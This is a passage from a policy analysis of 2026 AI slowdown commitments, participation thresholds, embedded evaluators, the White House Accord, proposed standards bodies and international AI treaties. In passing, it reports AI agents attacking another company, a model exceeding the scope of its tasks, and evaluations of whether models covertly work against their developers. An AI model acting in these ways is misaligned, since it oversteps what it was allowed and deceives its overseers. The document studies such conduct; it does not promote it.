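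The letter's signatories asked for the means to make a promise to slow down workable later, but they did not make such a promise, even a conditional one. A senior employee's signature also may not reflect the employer's position. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

### A matching promise on outside evaluators

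On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed slowing the rate at which companies improve their models, without halting training. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
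3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, regardless of what its rivals did. Altman replied the same day, writing of the evaluators, "We will do the same" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but promised nothing. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

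Altman made a *matching promise*, in which one company copies a step that another has already taken. He didn't say that OpenAI would stop if Anthropic did, so the promise includes no condition for ending it.

Promises to match rivals work only if someone is willing to go first. In the five-party example, the first two parties to hold back are worse off unless a third joins them. Companies should therefore find it easiest to match one another on steps that put a company at little disadvantage if it takes them alone, and letting in evaluators is probably one of these.

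Amodei relies on a similar process, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. An advantage in recruiting might well persuade a company to admit evaluators, but it seems much less likely to make up for losing its lead over rivals.

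### How the companies carried it out

In October, Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, the nonprofit that helped to develop if-then commitments, company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees may share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, but must withhold customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may publish its own assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require it to remove information in a few predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

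METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers, and those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. thezvi argues that the promise has not been fully kept, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is giving evaluators everything an employee would see. He thinks full access is expensive and annoying even for a well-meaning company, because it has intellectual property to protect. The exclusion of model architecture supports his point, though METR has a right to publish that many auditors lack.

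ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements OpenAI announced in November with four organizations. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Goodfire will analyze models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

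Depending on the study, these evaluators get some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code and training data. OpenAI called this a first phase and said longer "embedded engagements" would follow. Two months after Altman's promise, OpenAI had agreed to several specific studies but had not yet given a standing team the general access that METR has at Anthropic.

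METR now works inside both companies, which could help if they ever agree to slow down together. Another METR project at Anthropic has already shown why outside evidence matters. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR studied about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data, from mid-August to late October. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of a year earlier. Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could give, and members of METR's team disagreed on some points.

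METR's finding shows how much speed a company would give up by slowing down now, and so how tempting it would be to break a joint promise. It doesn't prove that Anthropic ignored Amodei's call to slow down, because METR compared the company's pace with its pace the year before, and Amodei published his essay in the middle of the period METR studied.

### The White House Accord

The heads of AI efforts at six companies came closer to a joint promise on September 29, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The leaders of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended but did not sign. The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

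Each company promised internal controls to monitor its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee them all. The controls must address cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems in unintended ways. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the document does not set up a common auditor or require a single method of testing. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards.

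The accord has no participation threshold. Each signatory is responsible for "developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), and commits to the controls whether or not a law requires them. If Meta failed to hire an auditor, OpenAI would still be committed to hiring one. Each signatory still got some of the assurance that a threshold provides, because it could see its main American rivals sign at the same time. But the accord doesn't limit how fast a company may develop its models, so it is much less restrictive than a pause would be.

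On December 3, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies to set dates. CNA (2026) gives the terms from a White House statement:

| Deadline | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
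| January 31, 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The deadlines make the accord easier to check, because anyone can ask on January 1 whether a company has hired an auditor, but they are much less useful for judging quality. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* quotes Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, who warned before the signing that independent auditing would be a "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" move until companies settled and published what they were committing to. Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators by December, and OpenAI linked its November agreements to the accord, so the deadline for hiring an auditor may matter most for the other four companies.

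### How far Anthropic went alone

In his November essay, Amodei also announced steps that Anthropic was taking by itself. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes the main ones. Anthropic delayed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also committed to waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable.

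Anthropic will wait 14 days when its rivals have no obligation to wait, but Amodei, its chief executive, wants Congress to require all of them to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how competition affects a company's restraint. Other things may explain part of it, since Amodei described the 14 days as an experiment and a small first step.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers Anthropic's offer hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models would separate the start of runaway self-improvement from extremely dangerous AI. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to only 12 weeks. The delay may be even shorter, because the promise lets Anthropic keep using its older models for the same research.

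The delay to pretraining is probably the larger sacrifice. Amodei called it "very substantial", given that American developers are so close together. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Google meanwhile released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18. This was not defection, because Google had never promised to match Anthropic, but it shows that a company that holds back without a threshold risks having its rivals continue to release models.

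### No threshold has been met

As far as the public record shows, no participation trigger among frontier developers had activated by early December 2026, and none of the companies' promises contained one. The table sorts the main statements by what would start each obligation.

| Statement | Type | What starts the obligation | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on embedded evaluators | Unilateral | Anthropic's own announcement | Six METR researchers at work |
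| OpenAI on embedded evaluators | Matching | OpenAI's own announcement, after Anthropic's | Agreements with four organizations |
| White House Accord | Joint, without a threshold | Each company's signature | Deadlines set |
| Anthropic on delays and waiting periods | Unilateral | Anthropic's own announcement | In effect |
| Anthropic on a pause | Statement of expectation | Verified slowdown by others near the frontier | Condition not met |
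| Proposed walkout by employees | Threshold | A set number of signatures at each company | Proposal only |

Companies slowed some of their work in 2026, but not because enough rivals had joined them. OpenAI paused training after its agents attacked another company. It also withheld its next Astra model after finding that the model did not stay within the scope of its tasks. Anthropic delayed its next model to improve security and alignment, although Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted this. Fear of their own models, or of the consequences of another incident, has so far influenced these companies more than promises from their rivals. This offers some support for danger triggers, but it is limited because each company chose the length of its own delay and could end it at any time.

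### A walkout with a threshold

The most detailed participation trigger for AI developers is in the May 2026 pledge described at the start, which would bind their employees. Researchers would stop working on more capable models for at least K months once the pledge had N signatures at each company. The author did not specify K or N.

Signers could keep the pledge by taking vacation or unpaid leave, by walking out against company policy, or by coming to work and agreeing to do only safety research. A website would publish the number of signatures at each company, using labels such as "Org A" instead of names, so signers could see when the threshold was close and prepare. Before opening the pledge, the organizers would survey researchers on which conditions they would accept.

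Requiring signatures at every company addresses the fear that a walkout at one would help another, but it also lets researchers at any one company keep the pledge from starting by not signing. Employees of the two Chinese companies on the author's list might attract government scrutiny if they joined. In the United States, many researchers depend on work visas, and someone on an H-1B visa who lost their job would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. The anonymous labels protect signers, but if one company is holding up the pledge, campaigners won't know which one to focus on.

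Employees may also have less power than the plan assumes. One commenter argued that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The author replied that most people think companies still need their researchers, but accepted that researchers may be running out of time to have a major impact. Anthropic's figures support both views. Its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, but people still chose most of the research directions. If AI takes over that role too, a walkout would slow development much less.

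The author thinks the pledge could be useful even if it never activates, because a count of people willing to risk their jobs would be stronger evidence than signatures on an open letter. A low count would also be informative, since it would undermine the case for letting the industry regulate itself. This is sensible, but a low count might only mean that researchers were afraid of being identified. When the plan appeared, its author was looking for someone else to lead it.

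### Whether the companies mean it

The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky replied to the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, "It is their company. They could just stop." On this view, a chief executive who says he will slow down if others do is avoiding a choice he could make today.

Some critics suspect a commercial motive. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public only days before its June essay, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. The timing is suggestive but inconclusive. A company preparing to sell shares might want to look responsible, but it would also have reason not to tell investors that it might have to stop development.

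Anthropic can reply that stopping alone would accomplish little. The prisoner's dilemma shows that this can be an honest reason for refusing to stop first, but it does not explain why a company would refuse to sign a promise that binds it only when its rivals stop too. Stop The AI Race's demand is therefore useful for distinguishing developers that continue only because their rivals do from those that would rather continue anyway. For the test to be fair, the promise would need terms that a careful company could sign, including a defined list of rivals and a way to check whether they have stopped.

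Anthropic's six-week delay is some evidence of good faith, because the company acted alone. The delay may not have cost much. Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the news, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of what investors think.

### Whether a joint promise would protect incumbents

Other critics fear that the largest companies would use a joint promise to protect their position. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies in one country would set the standards and the speed limits. He also opposed Amodei's idea of an antitrust waiver that would let these companies coordinate. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, made a similar complaint about the November essay. In his view, rules written for companies that can afford large legal teams would let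 those companies write the rules and shut others out.

The Next Web calls this charge unproven as an account of the companies' motives. But the risk doesn't depend on motive. If five developers agree to slow down and their ranking stays the same, all five benefit from less competition, even if they signed only because they feared the technology.

How serious this problem is depends on the terms of the agreement. Limiting only the most advanced models would hardly protect the leaders, because smaller companies could catch up, but adding expensive testing rules for everyone else would protect them. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is true of working with evaluators, but perhaps not of agreeing with rivals to limit the pace of development. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed,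 and he would keep companies liable for harm even when they comply with it. Neither measure would give Gomez's company a say in the rules.

### Whether China would join

The economist Christian Catalini responded to the July letter by asking, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" The signatories had largely accepted his premise, since they wrote that no company or country would slow down unilaterally.

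Amodei argues that a slowdown can be limited in ways that protect the American lead. He ranks possible agreements with China from easiest to hardest: a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as building biological weapons; joint testing before release; a speed limit on recursive self-improvement; and a full pause. In his view, slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage and could make development much safer.

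Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. This would make it safer for American companies to slow down but would give China less reason to join them. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Trump rejected a slowdown too, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

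The objection about China is strongest against a long pause. If American companies are six to 12 months ahead, they could slow down together for a few months without falling behind, even if no Chinese company joined. The threshold could then count only American developers, which would make it much easier to meet than the one Stop The AI Race demanded. An open-ended pause would need Chinese developers to join before it took effect, unless export controls slowed them about as much as the pause slowed everyone else.

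## Proposals for joint testing, shared compute and AI treaties

Researchers and AI companies have proposed several agreements on testing models, sharing computing power and limiting training. Most describe in detail what members must do if a model is dangerous, but contain much less detail on how many parties must join before any obligations take effect.

### Pausing together after a failed test

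Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI published an early proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, in 2023. If a developer's model failed safety tests, that developer and its rivals would all pause. Each would stop training and releasing the failed model or others like it, restrict access to similar models already in public use, and stop publishing related research.

The four versions of the scheme differ in what would make a rival developer pause. In the first, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure encourages it, so a developer that ignores the pressure gains ground on everyone who paused. In the second, developers agree in advance to pause under set conditions, and one that broke a binding agreement might be liable for breach of contract. In the third, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and the developers all agree to pause if any model fails.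 In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

A participation threshold would fit best in the second and third versions, since the first binds nobody and the fourth binds everyone the law covers. The auditor in the third version could also announce when the commitment takes effect, because it would have a contract with each member and would know how many had signed. A developer could probably leave by not renewing its contract, so the others would want contracts that last longer than any likely pause.

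Alaga and Schuett leave open how bad a result must be to count as a failure, and which models count as similar. Suppose a model from one of five developers turns out to give good advice on making a biological weapon. If every model of about the same size counts as similar, all five developers stop. If only models with the same design and training data count, the other four probably carry on.

The plan also asks members not to release frontier models for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies. That could keep out several leading Chinese developers, which rely on open release.

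The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that AI laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The question was about what a laboratory should do in general, so the result doesn't show how many experts would want a company to stop because of a rival's failure.

The paper singles out antitrust law as an obstacle, since rivals that agree to stop work may be illegally limiting competition. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to offer worse products and improve them more slowly. The newsletter suggests that the White House Accord, in which companies agreed to meet regularly about safety standards, might work as an antitrust waiver. That seems optimistic, because a voluntary document can't change antitrust law. Alaga and Schuett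 suggest the safer route of having an independent third party pass on news of a failed test, so that rivals don't have to deal with one another directly.

### A standards body for frontier models

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices American brokers under government oversight. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, AI companies would fund the body, but independent members would hold a majority on its board. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

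The proposed standards body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, and would exempt start-ups and academics whose models fall below them. According to the Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models*, Hassabis said the body could also take on "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". He did not specify who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, or how many developers would have to agree.

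The plan relies on access to the American market instead of a participation threshold. In the voluntary stage, a developer that skips the review can release its model up to a month before a rival that waits. In the mandatory stage, every developer that wants American customers has to pass the review, so no company needs a promise from the others. This requirement resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade bans, which left countries with little to gain by staying out.

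A market rule puts less pressure on a developer with few American customers. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* points out that access to the US market is the only reason Hassabis gave for foreign companies to submit to the tests. The rule also covers only models a company wants to release. A developer could keep an untested model to itself and use it to build the next one, which is what worries people most about recursive self-improvement.

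OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

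In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a fuller account of that report in Chinese, 李 writes that the White House had drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed new AI regulation. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, and accredit auditors. It would also define what the companies' existing safety promises require in practice. 李 reports that SAFA's planners had not decided who could join or whether it would test models itself. They expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round, but SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models reached its benchmarks. As far as the public record shows, the companies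 had not launched SAFA by early December 2026.

FINRA has authority over brokerages because federal law requires nearly all that deal with the public to belong to it, so a firm it expels loses most of its business. Without government backing, SAFA would lack this authority, and a developer that disliked its verdict could resign and release its model anyway. Rubio-Licht (2026) argues in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that outside evaluators need this kind of leverage because companies otherwise face no consequences for failing or refusing their tests.

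The founders could give SAFA a threshold, but its effect would depend heavily on which companies it included. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Including Meta would therefore give a veto to a company that opposes the project, but leaving it out would let it release models without the delay. Rubio-Licht reports that Musk wants SAFA's three founders, Meta and three or four top Chinese developers to let competitors test their models. Musk didn't say whether his own company would wait for all of them.

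### Pooling chips in one project

Some proposals would move the most advanced AI work into a laboratory shared by several countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews three of them. Each would allow only the shared laboratory to develop models above a set limit. Two measure the limit in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model.

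| Proposed laboratory | Only the laboratory may develop models above | Nobody may develop models above |
|---|---|---|
| Joint AI Safety Laboratory | 10²³ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Multinational AGI Consortium | 10²⁴ FLOP | – |
| International joint AI lab | A "tolerable" level of risk | An "unacceptable" level of risk, until adequate controls exist |

Companies have already trained models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the first plan would stop even the shared laboratory from training one on the scale of today's leading models.

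Pooling changes the incentives because a shared laboratory can exclude outsiders from its chips and results. In the five-party example from earlier sections, each party that contributes gives up 8 and creates a benefit of 3 for every party. If only members can receive the benefit, each of five members still gets 7, but a party that leaves gets 0 instead of 12. A threshold of three is then enough to bring in all five, because the fourth party would get 4 by joining and the fifth would get 7, compared with 0 outside.

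This works only if access depends on what a member delivers. A member that promised chips and then withheld them would get 12 if the laboratory kept letting it in, so members would again be tempted to withhold chips. The laboratory could prevent this by granting each member computing time in proportion to the chips it had installed.

Knowledge is harder to control, because a member that leaves can take what it has learned. In the earlier example, the value of staying falls from 70 to about 19 when only three rounds of cooperation are left, while each member's knowledge keeps growing. A member does better to leave at that point if its knowledge would be worth 20 to it working alone. A shared project could therefore hold together for years and break up just before it succeeds.

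A member that leaves still needs chips to use what it knows, so the members could keep their pooled chips where it can't seize them. This works like the deposits described earlier, but it may be a stronger deterrent, because losing its chips would directly lower that member's chance of building superintelligence first. The members would have to keep adding new chips, because older ones lose value quickly.

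If all five parties put their chips in one member's territory, that member could leave and keep them all. If each hosted a fifth of the chips, a member that left could seize about as many as it had contributed. Neutral hosts would avoid both problems, but few countries have enough spare electricity, and even fewer could refuse a superpower that wanted its chips back.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is a common model for a shared AI project, and the 1953 convention that created it set a participation threshold. The convention took effect once seven states, including the host, Switzerland, had ratified it and together accounted for at least 75 percent of the contributions. Britain and France were each due to pay just under 24 percent. If every other founder ratified, CERN could start with either Britain or France missing, but not with both missing.

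The three parts of this rule would suit a pool of AI chips, but a similar threshold based on chips would give the United States a veto. Under a 75 percent threshold, any party with more than a quarter of the total can block the agreement alone, and the United States has far more than that share of the world's AI chips. None of CERN's founders had so large a share, so Switzerland was the only state that could block the laboratory alone.

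CERN is a poor guide to what would happen if a member left a shared AI laboratory. CERN's convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results generally available, so a state that leaves takes no secrets with it and can go on reading the research. A shared AI laboratory would have to keep its most dangerous results secret, and a departing member could take knowledge of them with it.

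### Treaties that limit training

Scholefield and colleagues also propose their own Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Once a model exceeded a set amount of training compute, its developer would have to accept audits of the model and of the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

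The condition in the treaty's name concerns compute and risk, so it depends on the level of danger. The treaty would need a separate rule on how many states must ratify it before it takes effect. Without one, the Vienna Convention's default would require the consent of every state that negotiated the treaty.

Choosing the compute limit is itself difficult. Across the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, the lowest limit ranges from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Members also have to revise the limit, because better methods let developers build an equally capable model with less computing power. One proposal has members meet at least once a year to do this, while two researchers think revisions may be necessary every couple of months. At each review, a member that regrets joining can demand a looser limit in return for staying, much as Russia won larger forest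 credits before it ratified Kyoto.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, proposes a stricter treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above set limits.

MIRI's draft treaty requires a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing and, during that year, to help the others certify that it will be unable to develop or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. A state that complied would gain little by leaving. The drafters say these duties go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. They also suggest moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew.

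The draft treats non-members the same way, on the principle that no state can be allowed to create superintelligence. The exit duties are meant to reduce the need for "protective actions" against a state that leaves. Such actions deal with a state that leaves because it expects to win a decisive prize, but only if the other members would really take them against a nuclear-armed state. The members might prefer to carry on without that state, as in the five-party example.

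*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), an earlier MIRI research agenda, separates the ability to stop AI development from the decision to stop it. It calls the laws, institutions and technology needed for a halt an "Off Switch", and argues that governments should build one even if they disagree about whether to use it. States could set a low participation threshold for building this system and a higher one for using it. Signatories of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty did something similar when they built its monitoring network, although the treaty has never taken effect.

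### How a treaty would end

Most writers on AI treaties have focused on setting limits and given little thought to lifting them. An exception is *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, which assumes that China and the members of NATO have already agreed to cap training compute and examines when they should raise the cap. None of the arms control and environmental agreements it surveys lists conditions for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose.

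The paper compares several ways to end an AI treaty. A fixed date is easy to verify, but developers that expect the limits to lapse can spend the final months preparing to race. A council of experts could judge whether the risk had fallen, but governments might weigh the dangers differently and resent being overruled. As a compromise, the paper recommends keeping the limits for a fixed period while a new organization works out the conditions for safe development. Members could then raise the limits in steps.

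That plan postpones the hardest bargaining to a time when nobody knows who will be ahead. This could help, because a state that can't predict its position has more reason to accept fair conditions. But members need to know whether the cap stays or lapses if the organization hasn't reached agreement by the end of the period. If the cap lapses, a state that wants to race will gain from a deadlock.

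The paper also proposes letting a member leave early in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The main risk it identifies is that an outsider acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest builders have completed a frontier data center in about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction started would be free to respond by the time the data center was finished. If the member had to wait 12 months, as in MIRI's draft, the outsider could train for eight months before the member was free to respond.

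MIRI's longer notice period protects the remaining members when one leaves, while the shorter period protects a member from an outsider. One rule could do both by requiring 12 months' notice in general but only four when inspectors confirm that an outsider is building a large data center. Four months is short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 international agreements that the paper cites.

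Even if a treaty has no exit clause, a state might claim a right to leave because an outsider is close to overtaking the members. The Vienna Convention allows withdrawal in rare cases after a fundamental change of circumstances, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests that this situation might qualify. But the parties must not have foreseen the change, so drafters who discuss the danger openly would make the argument harder to use later. They would do better to write an explicit release clause.

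### The designs side by side

| Design | Intended members | What sets off the main duty | What members owe | What holds members in or outsiders back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coordinated Pausing* | Ideally all frontier developers | A model fails danger tests | Pause work on similar models | Public pressure, contracts or law, depending on the version |
| Hassabis's standards body | Developers whose models meet its benchmarks | A frontier model nears release | Submit it for review, up to 30 days ahead | In the mandatory stage, loss of the US market |
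| SAFA | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic; rules for others undecided | Undecided | Standards not yet written | Undecided |
| Shared laboratories | States | A project exceeds a limit on compute or risk | Leave such work to the laboratory | A ban on the same work elsewhere |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | States | A model exceeds a compute limit | Accept audits | Safety institutes that can pause development |
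| MIRI's draft | A coalition led by the United States and China | Training would exceed the treaty's limits | Stay below the limits | 12 months' notice with checks on the leaver; outsiders may not build superintelligence either |
| *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* | NATO members and China, assumed to have signed | Training would exceed a compute limit | Stay below the limit | Four months' notice; pressure on outsiders to sign |

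In every design except SAFA, whose trigger is undecided, the main duty starts when a model or project reaches some level of danger, size or readiness. A participation threshold could be added to any of the designs without rewriting its main duty. SAFA has the most gaps but may also be the closest to starting.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Any AI treaty would depend on the United States and China, the two countries with the leading developers. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" at a summit in September 2026, and that the White House said it would meet by November.

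Describing the purpose of the US-China AI dialogue in a November speech, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries are setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents and expect to share good practices for testing advanced models before release (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, 2026). He also said the two sides should have no illusions about their differences (*Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Mint).

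Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Afterward, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called more generally for coordination to keep AI under human control. Without an agreed text, each government can later describe the promise in its own way, and neither could prove that the other had broken it.

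Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and China objected. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

None of the announced terms limits what either country may build, so the dialogue gives neither much reason to leave or to cheat. It could still help a later treaty, because each side can ask the other about a suspicious training run or a rogue agent before assuming the worst. A shared testing method would also make it easier to agree on which models a treaty covers. But Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, so a joint limit seems unlikely while he holds that view.

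### Whether everyone has to join

One reason to let an agreement take effect with only a few parties is that few actors could build the most dangerous systems soon. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, treat the race as one between the United States and China, and think China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an agreement between the two governments could remove most of the near-term danger.

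Every additional required member also makes activation less likely. Suppose each state has a 90 percent chance of ratifying, independently of the others. A treaty that needs only the United States and China would start 81 percent of the time. One that needs all 32 NATO members and China would start about 3 percent of the time. A treaty that needs any 25 of those 33 states would be much more likely to start, but it could do so without the United States or China, the two states that matter most.

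The Paris call for AI safety and security, a November 2026 declaration, shows the problem with relying on whoever is willing to join. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, six countries and ten companies have signed, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems that go badly wrong. The declaration is open to everyone, but the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not signed.

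The case for a global threshold is that if members stop, developers elsewhere can catch up, and companies that dislike the rules can move to a country that has none. The chip supply chain also runs through countries that don't lead in AI models. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of them. A list of states near the frontier would omit the Netherlands and Taiwan, although a treaty could hardly keep chips from outsiders without their help. Including Taiwan would be especially difficult, since China does not accept it as a state.

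Legitimacy also matters because a loss of control over AI would threaten people everywhere, including those whose governments had no say in the rules. ITPro reports that in June 2026 China proposed a worldwide AI body that any country could join and that the United States would not lead. In October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries similarly asked for an international body to set standards for containing advanced AI systems and keep a register of serious incidents (CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*). Countries might be more willing to enforce rules they had helped write.

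How long the commitment has to last can settle much of this disagreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* estimates that the United States leads China by around seven months. American developers could therefore stop alone for about seven months, or work at half speed for about 14 months, before Chinese developers working at their current pace caught up.

Barnett and Scher think a halt might have to last for decades, during which almost any country with enough electricity and chips could become a danger. But if the treaty took effect only after every such country joined, it might start too late to matter. It would make more sense to activate the treaty once the United States and China have joined, leave it open to everyone else, and restrict chip sales to countries that stay out. The members would then have time to bring in the next country before it catches up.

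The list of required parties would also need a way to change. The nuclear test ban still depends on 44 states that its drafters chose in 1996. In AI, a company that hardly matters when negotiations open could be at the frontier by the time the agreement starts. Hassabis's benchmarks would deal with this by covering any developer whose model reached them. But if the agreement could start only once every such developer had joined, new arrivals could delay it indefinitely. The drafters could set a date after which no developer is added to the list required for the agreement to start, and give developers that reach the frontier later a few months to join before members cut off their chip supply.

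## Who decides that the threshold is met or a member has cheated

A member that regrets its promise can dispute the count of members, accuse another member of cheating, or claim that the agreement was never legal, rather than break the promise openly. Most proposals for an AI pause don't specify who would rule on these disputes.

### Which developers count

A pause that requires all major developers to join can't start until someone decides which developers are major. Suppose five developers have signed, and a sixth company has a model eight months behind the best. A signatory that wants to begin will call the sixth company minor, while one that is having second thoughts can call it major and insist that the threshold has not been met.

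Drafters could define the list by name, test score or computing power. Names go out of date. Elon Musk's company, for example, already appears as xAI in some documents and SpaceXAI in others. A developer can stay below a test score by keeping its best model private. Computing power is easier to measure, but companies can rent it. In a 2025 RAND working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues therefore see a need for commitments from every state that hosts AI chips on a large scale, since such a state could misuse the chips itself or rent them to a member.

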